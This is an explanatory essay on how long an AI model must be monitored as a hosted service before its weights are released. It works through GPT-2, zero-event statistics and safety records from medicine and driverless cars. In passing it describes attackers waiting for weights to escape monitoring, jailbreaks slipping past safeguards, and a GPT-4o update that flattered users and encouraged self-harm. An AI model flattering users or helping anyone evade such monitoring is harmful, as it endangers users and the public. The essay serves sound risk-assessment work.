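# How long an AI model must run as a hosted service before rare catastrophic misuse would show

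## What an observation window is and what it would have to show

An observation window is a period in which an AI developer offers a model only as an online service, watches how people use it, and weighs that record when deciding whether to publish the model for anyone to download. Publication cannot be undone, so the idea appeals most to people who worry about rare, catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon. Whether six months with no bad findings means release is probably safe, as supporters argue, depends on what the developer was counting, how much people used the model, and how likely anyone was to notice a real case.

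### Hosted deployment and open weights

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. Under hosted deployment, the file stays on the servers of the developer or a partner company, and users reach the model through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Every request passes through machines that the host controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this allows a host to do: monitor usage, limit the number of requests, detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer do any of this for that copy.

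An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, since a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. After release, the developer can also no longer see patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

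A developer can roll back a hosted model but cannot recall an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same reason for delaying a planned open-weight release in July 2025, writing, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

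This asymmetry is the main reason to gather evidence first. A developer can still release the weights after waiting too long, but it can't undo releasing them too early. Waiting does delay the benefits of open weights, which let outsiders inspect a model, do research on it and run it privately. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that restriction can hold back ordinary defenders more than well-resourced attackers, who may steal the model or find a substitute. An observation window also lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

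### GPT-2 and the inference from silence

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, which was new, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI published the model's four sizes one at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

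In this "staged release", people downloaded the smaller models and ran them on their own machines rather than through a hosted service, so OpenAI had no usage logs. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI instead monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and a small number of explicit plans, but no successful misuse. They added that this did not rule misuse out, because state-level groups are much harder to monitor.

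In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan to publish the largest one. In November it published the largest model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledging that it could not know of all threats. OpenAI (2024) later wrote in a comment to a US government agency that not observing significant misuse "gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights."

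Quiet forums were only one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the largest GPT-2 model in 2019. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the weights gave less and less protection. Tests on readers also suggested that the largest model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the model before it.

The forums also showed less activity than was actually taking place. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, shortly before the full release of GPT-2, Max Weiss used a bot built on its smallest version to submit comments to a US government website that was collecting public comments on a Medicaid proposal. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss 2019) reports that the bot submitted 1,001 comments, more than half of all those the site received, and that people who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better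 than chance. Weiss was doing research and withdrew the comments. Technology Science dates his study 18 December, when the full weights were already public. A hostile campaign run the same way might not have left any trace on a forum either.

Even so, the 2019 inference was not unreasonable for the harm in question. Spam and fake articles are high-volume activities, so if GPT-2 had been very useful for them, some examples would probably have appeared within nine months, and a mistake would only have meant more spam. With a biological weapon, the expected number of cases is tiny and a single one may be a catastrophe, so finding none over the same period is weaker evidence for a decision with much higher stakes.

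Hosting gives a developer a better view than OpenAI had in 2019. The company offered GPT-3, its next model, through an API, partly because it could not predict how people would use the model and wanted to be able to respond. It later worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Watching forums had been unlikely to catch users like these. OpenAI noted that with open weights, the hackers could have run the model on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

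### Which event to count

"No incidents" can mean different things, because several steps separate a question typed into a chatbot from a disaster. Each step has a different event to count and different people who could see it.

| Step | Event to count | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A user asks for help with a dangerous task | The host, in its logs |
| Useful answer | The model gives help that the user could not easily get elsewhere | The host, if someone with the right expertise reads the exchange |
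| Preparation | The user acquires materials or starts practical work | Suppliers, acquaintances, police; the host only if the user keeps asking |
| Attempt | The user tries to make or use a weapon | Police and intelligence services, or nobody |
| Harm | People are injured or killed | Hospitals and investigators, who may never learn that AI played a part |

Fewer people reach each successive step between a dangerous request and an attack. Many who ask alarming questions are students, novelists, safety testers or just curious, and most of those with real intent give up or fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are four steps and one in ten people gets past each. Ten thousand accounts making dangerous requests would then lead to one attack. A busy service might log requests from all ten thousand accounts within weeks, while the attack might not happen for years.

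The choice of event involves a trade-off. Requests are frequent enough to count, but they reveal little about how many people would go on to hurt anyone. Attacks would be conclusive but are far too rare to wait for. Much of the practical interest is therefore in precursors, which are earlier and more frequent signs of an attempt, such as an account that pursues a suspicious line of research for weeks. A precursor is useful only to the extent that it predicts the outcome people care about, and catastrophic misuse has hardly any completed cases from which to measure this.

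A would-be attacker's use of the model also does not prove that the model mattered, because a search engine might have supplied the same things just as well. The relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success, or cuts the time needed, compared with the other tools available.

### Where a window sits among other kinds of evidence

Watching real users is one of several ways to judge whether people will misuse a model. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts these methods into three stages.

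- **Plausibility:** can the system do the harmful thing at all? Researchers mostly answer this by red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker. When they fail, the model may be incapable, or they may have missed the prompt or tool that would have worked.
- **Performance:** how well, how reliably and how cheaply does it do it, and does it beat the alternatives? This is where benchmarks and controlled experiments come in, including measurements of uplift.
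- **Observed use:** do people actually use it this way? The evidence comes from providers' monitoring, journalists and open-source investigators, and databases of incidents.

OpenAI had evidence on plausibility, performance and observed use for GPT-2. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed plausibility by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on extremist texts, after which it produced consistent propaganda. Cornell researchers measured performance by having people rate the credibility of the model's output. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. The forum monitoring was the only source of evidence on observed use.

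An observation window belongs to this last stage, and it can reveal what malicious people want and bother to do, which laboratory tests cannot. Analysts often guess wrong about that. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but instead criminals used encryption to hide. They suggest recording the application, actor and frequency of each misuse, since one terrorist asking a model one question is a very different finding from dozens of groups returning with follow-up questions that suggest action offline.

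They also warn that patterns of use observed in one system today may not hold for other systems or in later years. This is a serious problem for open weights, because release changes the conditions of use. During the observation window, the model has its safeguards on, and the company hosting it can monitor users, ban them, or call the police. After release, users can remove the safeguards and work unmonitored. Someone planning an attack has good reason to wait for release, and the hosted record will contain no sign of anyone who does.

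A developer can narrow the gap by letting users fine-tune a hosted model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI company Thinking Machines sets out its own approach, proposes this as an intermediate stage. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this to prepare for release would typically not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Users would still know, however, that the model was on someone else's servers.

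### Detecting a problem and ruling one out

Observation windows have no standard length. Thinking Machines lists as an open question what evidence is needed to move from one stage to the next. Setting a length is difficult partly because a window could serve two different aims, which need different amounts of evidence.

An observation window can be used to detect a problem that exists or to rule out a rate of misuse above some tolerable level. A single confirmed case may be enough for detection. If the developer finds in its logs that a competent group got real help with a pathogen, it has learned what it needed to know, whether that took two days or two years. Ruling out a rate above the tolerable level requires a long enough period without cases, under conditions in which the developer would have detected them. The lower the tolerable level, the longer that period must be.

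A baker, for example, might worry that a new supplier's flour contains small stones. The event is a stone in a loaf, and the base rate is how often that happens, say one loaf in a thousand. Exposure is the amount of observation in which the event could have occurred, here the number of loaves sold. Suppose the baker sells 300 loaves and hears no complaints, and for now that every customer eats the bread at once and would complain about a stone.

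Power is the probability that a trial of a given size detects a problem that exists. If one loaf in 100 contains a stone, a sample of 300 loaves will include at least one bad loaf about 95 percent of the time. If the rate is one in 1,000, the probability falls to about 26 percent, so a supplier with that fault would usually pass inspection.

The upper bound is the highest base rate still compatible with what the baker saw, at a stated level of confidence. After 300 loaves without a complaint, it is about one in 100 at 95 percent confidence, because if the true rate were higher, such a run would happen less than one time in 20. The baker can therefore rule out a stone in one loaf in 50 but not in one loaf in 1,000, so if one in 1,000 is too many, the trial was too short.

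Exposure for a hosted model could be measured in account-years (one account active for one year) or calendar years, and the base rate in attempts per year, per account or per malicious actor. The choice matters because adding a million accounts whose owners would never build a weapon barely raises the chance of seeing someone who would.

Some misuse is never recognised or reported. The detection probability is the share of real events that someone recognises and reports. For AI misuse, someone must both discover the plot and connect it to a model. Other events come to light only after a surfacing delay, which runs from the model's use in an attempt to the moment anyone recognises what happened. A weapons project may take far longer than the observation window lasts.

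Both problems make a record with no incidents weaker evidence. If 100 of the 300 loaves are still in freezers and only half of the customers who found a stone would complain, the baker has an effective exposure of 100 loaves, and the upper bound rises from about one loaf in 100 to about three, even though there are still no complaints. To make the same correction, a developer needs to know what share of plots are discovered and how long that takes, and it can't get either figure from its own logs.

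## The arithmetic of seeing no events

The baker's figures all come from one formula, which also applies to events spread over time. It gives the probability of seeing at least one event for a given base rate and amount of exposure. It can also be solved for the base rate, which gives an upper bound when the record contains no events. The calculations below assume that someone recognises every event as soon as it happens. This assumption is generous, because a realistic detection probability and surfacing delay can only make a record with no events weaker evidence of a low base rate.

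### The chance of at least one event

Suppose serious misuse attempts happen once a year on average, and a developer watches for six months. The expected number of attempts is the rate multiplied by the exposure, which is 0.5. To turn this into a probability, cut the six months into n slices, each so short that two attempts almost never fall in the same one. Each slice then contains an attempt with probability 0.5/n. If the slices are independent, the probability that all of them are empty is (1 − 0.5/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−0.5), where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. That comes to about 0.61, so the developer has a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. In general:

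probability of at least one event = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

Statisticians call this the Poisson model. *Going from the incidence rate (or hazard rate) function to the risk* (Hanley, 2018) uses needle injuries among hospital interns to explain why the expected number of events is not itself a probability. Interns suffer a first injury at a rate of about 0.0975 a month, or 1.17 a year, and no probability can exceed 1. Hanley imagines a post that is always filled, with a new intern taking over whenever the current one is injured. The post sees an average of 1.17 injuries a year, but the original intern's chance of getting through the year unhurt is exp(−1.17), or 31 percent, so the risk is 69 percent. The average is higher than the risk because it counts every injury, while the risk counts a year with several injuries only once.

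The same formula gives the power of an observation window:

| True rate of events | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 a year | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1 a year (one a decade) | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

If misuse events occur ten times a year on average, a developer has about a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one within three months. At one event a year, the chance of seeing none is still more than a third after twelve months, and it takes three years to fall to 5 percent. At one event a decade, the chance of seeing none is about 95 percent after six months, and waiting another six months lowers it by less than five percentage points.

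These figures assume a steady rate, but Hanley shows that the formula also works for a changing rate if one uses the total number of events expected over the period. This matters for a new model because would-be attackers may need time to hear about it and learn what it can do. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from zero at launch to two events a year after twelve months. The expected total for the first year is still one event, but only a quarter of that total falls in the first six months, so the power of a six-month window drops from 39 to 22 percent.

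### The rule of three

If the window ends with no events, the developer can put an upper bound on the event rate. The usual 95 percent bound is the rate at which a window with no events would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting exp(−rate × exposure) equal to 0.05 gives a rate × exposure of 2.996, so the bound is about 3 divided by the exposure. For 99 percent confidence, it is about 4.6 divided by the exposure.

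This "rule of three" is a standard tool in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to assessing evidence on drug safety, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The best-known account is Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1983. One example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients, too few to show that it was safer. The upper bound on its risk was 3/167, or 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would itself have caused no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78 percent of the time.

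Surgeons made the same mistake when keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) as a short reminder because surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. They recommend the 3/n formula for more than 30 patients. With fewer, the exact calculation gives a slightly lower bound. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact calculation to a rule that lets an automated system act unattended after ten clean approvals. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 25.9 percent, compared with 30 percent by the 3/n formula.

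If a hosted model runs for three months with no events, the upper bound on the rate is 12 events a year. After six months with none, the bound is 6 a year, and after twelve months it is 3 a year. These bounds are far too high for the kind of harm that worries people about open weights. Suppose a government would accept at most one catastrophic attack in 1,000 years. Ruling out a higher rate by watching for attacks would take about 3,000 years without one. The six-month bound is 6,000 times too high, and no plausible extension of the window would lower it enough, which is why there is interest in precursors.

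The bound is an upper limit on the rate, though it is easy to misread as an estimate. Six months without an attack leaves a rate of six a year possible, without suggesting that the rate is that high. According to the guide to drug-safety evidence, regulators use the rule of three to assign frequency categories to some side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

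Adding upper bounds together also makes the total too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because this pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5 percent level. Suppose a developer counts biological and chemical attempts separately for a year and sees neither. Each has an upper bound of 3 a year, so adding them gives 6, but applying the rule to both kinds counted together gives an upper bound of only 3.

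### Conditions for using the bound

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compile medical evidence, recommends checking two things about any report of zero events: how thoroughly the researchers searched for events, and how many patients they studied for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients and the length of the study, and a poor search reduces the effective exposure.

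The developer also has to fix the event and the length of the window in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) warns that a bound valid at one fixed time may fail if testers keep checking it and use the result to decide whether to continue. With a hosted model, the most likely mistake is to restart the window after an incident. For example, a developer might require six months without an incident before release, have one in the second month, patch the safeguards and start again. If the patches do nothing and incidents continue at six a year, any given six-month stretch has only a 5 percent chance of having none. But a team that restarts after every incident will eventually get six quiet months, after a little over three years on average. Those months would look the same as if the patches had worked, so anyone judging them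 needs to see the whole history.

Watching for many kinds of harm causes a similar difficulty. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) concerns guarantees that hold together for all the possible outcomes that have not appeared in a sample. Under a simple correction, a developer that tracks 20 kinds of misuse, sees none, and wants 95 percent confidence that all 20 bounds hold needs 99.75 percent confidence in each. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 6, so the window must be twice as long for the same bounds.

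Perhaps the most demanding condition is that the window resembles the situation the developer wants to know about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a larger sample cannot make up for a mismatch. Suppose a model causes harm only in response to certain inputs. If the test almost never includes them and real use consists mostly of them, a clean test sets no limit on the harm in real use. Kaur is discussing sets of test prompts, but the argument also applies to a hosted service whose most dangerous potential users are waiting for the weights. More months of hosting would tighten the bound on hosted misuse but would not bound misuse after release, unless there were independent reason to think the two rates were linked.

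### Accounts or calendar years

Any rate needs a unit of exposure. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* (Rose, Geist and Bruschettini, 2025) defines this unit by what researchers count events on and what they count them over. In its main example, a trial of caffeine for premature babies, events are counted on infants over hours, so the unit is the infant-hour. For a hosted model, the unit might be the account-year. That unit makes large services look very informative, because a service with 100 million accounts collects more account-years in a week than one with a million accounts collects in a year.

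For some problems that impression is correct. A fault such as deceiving a user about which tools the model has used might appear in any ordinary conversation, so every conversation is a test for it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI study using about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments. Before looking at the results for one of the models, the researchers recorded a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 0.003 percent. By the rule of three, excluding a fault that frequent takes about 100,000 conversations without a case, which a popular service can supply very quickly.

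A low rate can still mean many events when use is heavy enough. A fault just under that threshold would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Similarly, if one million accounts use a model for a year without producing the event, the upper bound on its rate is three per million accounts per year. If use then grew to a billion accounts, about 3,000 events a year would still be consistent with that record. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes the same point about automated actions. About 600 trials without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 0.5 percent, but at that rate 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3 percent chance of at least one.

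Once a model's weights are open, the developer can no longer log use, so nobody knows what number to multiply by. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable hosted systems and technical monitoring of publicly hosted derivatives. These may reveal new kinds of misuse, but they do not show how many users there are.

#### When more users add no information

The account-year is usually the wrong unit for catastrophic misuse. Suppose ten groups in the world have both the ability and the desire to build a biological weapon with a model's help, and each makes an attempt once a decade on average, for a total of one attempt a year. If all ten already use the service, the chance of at least one attempt in six months is 39 percent. That chance is the same whether the service has one million other users or 100 million, because none of them would make an attempt.

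Expressing the bound per account can make a larger service look safer than a smaller one on the same evidence. Six months with a million accounts and no observed attempts amounts to 500,000 account-years, which gives an upper bound of 6 attempts per million account-years. With 100 million accounts, the bound falls to 0.06 per million account-years, which looks a hundred times safer. But multiplying each bound by the number of accounts gives an upper bound of 6 attempts a year in both cases. The larger service's developer has learned nothing more about the total, because both developers watched the same small population of potential attackers for the same six months.

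Rose and colleagues describe counts as "zero-inflated" when they include a subpopulation with a low risk of the event, which adds extra zeros. Nearly every account on a general-purpose chatbot belongs to such a subpopulation.

Adding users helps if they include more of the dangerous groups. If only five of the ten groups use the service, the six-month power is 22 percent, and it rises to 39 percent once the other five join. A free, widely available model is therefore a better test than one offered to a few hundred vetted companies, which may include none of the dangerous groups. Once all the dangerous groups are using the service, only calendar time adds exposure. A developer cannot easily tell when they have all joined, since they do not identify themselves.

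The same reasoning applies to the figure of 3,000 events among a billion accounts. If the world has only a few dozen capable groups, 3,000 serious attempts a year is unrealistic. The calculation is valid as a bound, but anyone who knows roughly how many capable groups exist can make a better estimate. When a figure looks reassuringly low, the developer should likewise ask how many people with the ability and intent were likely to have been among the users, and for how long.

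### Events that come in clusters

The Poisson formula also requires that one event does not make another more likely. Misuse often breaks this condition, because a group that gets useful help will come back, open more accounts and try related questions. Ten misuse events a year may therefore come from ten separate people or from one group in a single burst. A six-month window has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one event if the events come from separate people, but a 39 percent chance if they come in one burst a year, even though the average number of events is the same.

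Seeing no events is weaker evidence of a low event rate when events come in bursts. After six months without events, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 bursts a year. If each burst contains ten events, the record is compatible with up to 60 events a year instead of 6.

Survey statisticians often correct for clustering with a "design effect", which is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of observations in a cluster. The term ρ measures how alike the observations within a cluster are, from 0 (no more than any two at random) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. In Kaur's example, families of 25 similar test prompts with a ρ of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Requests from the same account are likely to be much more alike.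 If a million requests come from 20,000 accounts and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is about 39,000. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation for counts of rare events, but clustering always makes a clean record more likely at a given average rate.

Kaur applies the same logic to expert testers. Someone who sends a model 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting over with a different person. By analogy, the natural unit for a misuse investigation is the actor or the campaign, so a developer should link accounts that seem to belong to the same people before counting.

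A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety if attackers can keep their progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a clean record of single attempts implies about a campaign of many attempts. In one example, a dangerous task has four milestones, and an AI agent has failed ten out of ten tests at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record shows with 97.5 percent confidence that a campaign of up to 169 attempts has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the whole task. If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

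The analysis is about AI agents, but a person working with downloaded weights is much like an agent that keeps its progress after a failure. The person loses some time and materials when a step fails, but no host can close their account. On a hosted service, a ban may set the same person back much further. The same success rate per attempt could therefore lead to far more completed projects after the weights are released.

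Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how a hidden common cause makes the calculation wrong. Suppose that in one campaign out of 100 some unseen factor makes every attempt succeed, and that in all the others every attempt fails. If two steps are tested separately, each time in a fresh campaign, each step will show a success rate of 1 percent. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both steps in one campaign, but the true figure is 1 in 100. For a hosted model, the common factor could be a newly published jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. Before anyone finds it, the logs show no successful misuse. Afterwards, many people may succeed in the same week, and the earlier months without events would have given little hint of it.

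### Detecting an increase in an existing rate

The calculation so far assumes that one event is enough to reveal a problem. That is reasonable if the event could not have happened without the model, but people tried to make biological and chemical weapons long before chatbots existed. If the developer or a government counts all attempts, some would have happened anyway, so it has to detect an increase over the usual number, which takes much more data.

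Suppose ten attempts would normally occur on average during the observation period, and the model doubles this to 20. Counts vary by chance, so 13 or 14 attempts would be unremarkable in an ordinary period. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 percent, the threshold has to be 16. If the true average has risen to 20, the count reaches 16 about 84 percent of the time. Detecting a doubling with the conventional 80 percent power therefore requires roughly ten expected background events.

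Most monitoring systems check the data as they arrive instead of waiting for the end, and this costs some power. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculate exact figures for vaccine and drug monitoring. The ranges in the table reflect their different rules for how many events must occur before the system may raise an alarm:

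| Expected background events | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19–23% |
| 5 | 45–56% |
| 10 | 69–80% |
| 20 | 92–96% |

If the background is one attempt a year, it takes ten years to accumulate ten expected background events, and by then the model would have contributed about ten extra attempts. With no background, 1.6 expected events would give an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one. A short window can still detect a large increase. With one expected background event, Kulldorff and Silva find a power of about 99 percent for a tenfold increase. If attempts normally occur twice a year, six months of monitoring would thus almost certainly reveal a rise to 20 a year, but would usually miss a rise to four.

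Their calculation treats the background rate as known. When it isn't, researchers need a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver trouble, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases among these patients even without the drug, so they added groups of patients who had not taken it. A model that is available worldwide has no obvious comparison group, because researchers can't observe a world without it.

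A developer can avoid part of the problem by counting only attempts that its logs link to its own model. The baseline for such attempts is zero before the model exists, so a single case is informative. But the count may include cases in which the model gave no uplift.

### Two hypotheses and a prior

A 95 percent bound does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying below it. Calculating the probability that a model is dangerous also requires a prior, the probability one would have assigned before the window began. Bayes' rule combines this prior with what was observed during the window.

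Suppose a model leads to either one serious attempt a year or one in a hundred years, a rate of 0.01 a year, and someone considers the two equally likely. The probability of six months without an attempt is exp(−0.5), or 0.607, at the high rate and exp(−0.005), or 0.995, at the low one. After six such months, this person's probability for the high rate falls from 50 percent to 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.995), or about 38 percent. Their estimate of the chance of at least one attempt in the following year, if hosting continued under the same conditions, falls from 32 percent to 25 percent.

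People who start elsewhere end up elsewhere:

| Initial probability of the high rate | After 6 quiet months | After 12 quiet months | After 3 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 77% | 32% |
| 50% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 0.6% |

Six months without an event multiplies the odds on the high rate by about 0.61 for everyone in the table. This factor, the likelihood ratio, is all the evidence the observation window provides. It is too weak to bring a worried person and an unworried one close to agreement, and most of their remaining difference comes from the odds they started with.

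The result also depends on which rates one compares. If the dangerous possibility is ten attempts a year, six months with no events reduce its probability from 50 percent to less than 1 percent. If it is one attempt a decade, the probability falls only to 49 percent. Kaur finds the same pattern for sets of test prompts. When 520 prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000 is 0.77. As the harm becomes rarer, the ratio gets closer to 1, which would be no evidence.

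A single event changes the probabilities much more than a period without any. One attempt in the six months would raise the probability of the high rate from 50 to 98 percent, because an attempt is about 61 times more likely under the high rate than under the low one. For rare events, an observation window can therefore provide a strong reason not to release the weights, but usually only a weak reason to release them.

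*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that choosing a neutral prior does not remove the dependence on a prior when the count is zero. Statisticians have several standard priors intended to express ignorance, and these lead to similar answers when there are plenty of events. With no events in ten trials, however, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate ranges from almost zero to 23.8 percent, depending on the prior. Williams and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in their ChatGPT data, where some behaviours had a count of zero. To compare ratios, they added half an event to each count, a common adjustment that corresponds to one of these priors. For zero cases in 100,000 conversations, it gives a rate of about 0.0005 percent, a sixth of the rule-of-three bound.

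Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects existing knowledge. In the contrast agent example, they suppose that doctors initially expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95 percent chance that its risk is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctors can be 95 percent sure that the risk is below 0.11 percent, compared with 1.8 percent by the rule of three. The data are the same, so the difference comes from the long record of a similar product. A developer releasing the latest in a series of similar models may have a comparable record. If the new model has new biological abilities, though, the developer has much less relevant evidence, and relying on the record of older models would assume away the change that people are worried about.

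Deliberately pessimistic figures can also make a real danger look less likely. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. With the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate, the chance that Casey had the disorder comes out at 1.8 percent. The researchers' own estimate, after consulting medical experts, was 5.3 percent. A developer could make the same error if its monitoring system has never raised a false alarm about a weapons project and then flags an account. If investigators use the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the record, they will underestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

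How low the probability must fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's formula justifies release once the odds that the model is dangerous, multiplied by how many times worse a bad release is than an unnecessary delay, are no more than 1. Suppose a bad release is 100 times worse than a delay, and someone initially considers a rate of one attempt a year and a rate of one attempt a century equally likely. The quiet period would then have to last about 4.7 years. If they instead start with a 10 percent probability of the higher rate, the period shortens to 2.4 years. If they start at even odds but judge a bad release 10,000 times worse than a delay, it lengthens to 9.3 years.

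## What cars, medicines and critical software show about waiting for rare failures

Carmakers, aircraft engineers and drug regulators have had to decide how long a product must go without failures before anyone should trust it. Their records provide real figures for the calculations above, and failures in these fields are much easier to count than misuse.

### How far a driverless car must go without a death

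In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles driverless cars would have to cover without a death to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. They treated every mile as a trial with the same small chance of a death. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. They set this probability at 5 percent for a car no safer than a human driver, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(R). At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. This is the rule of three with miles as the unit of exposure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

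Less severe outcomes need far fewer miles, and proving an improvement needs far more:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show that cars are no worse (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show that cars are 20% better (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

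Proving that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes many miles because both cause deaths, and at similar rates. If the cars were 20 percent safer, a test of 5 billion miles would still fail to show it half the time. If they were only 5 percent safer, a test would need 215 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it.

A safe fleet can also fail the shorter test. A fleet ten times safer than human drivers would have a 26 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

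Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because the calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so it could change again during a long test. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe before they went on sale, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

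*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), an early reply on a system safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes rather than deaths, which would cut the requirement to about a million miles. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and they work the same way whoever is driving. The argument for counting precursors is fairly strong for cars because decades of records show how often a crash kills, but for AI misuse nobody has a comparable ratio of suspicious accounts to attacks.

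### What 271 million driverless miles have settled

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the RAND distance. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

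Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. If we treat the human figure as exact, a Poisson calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 85 percent for the reduction. The interval for serious crashes is wider, about 85 to 99 percent, because Waymo had only about three, where humans would have had 58.

For injuries, the human benchmark adds more uncertainty than chance does. Waymo raises this benchmark because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74 percent.

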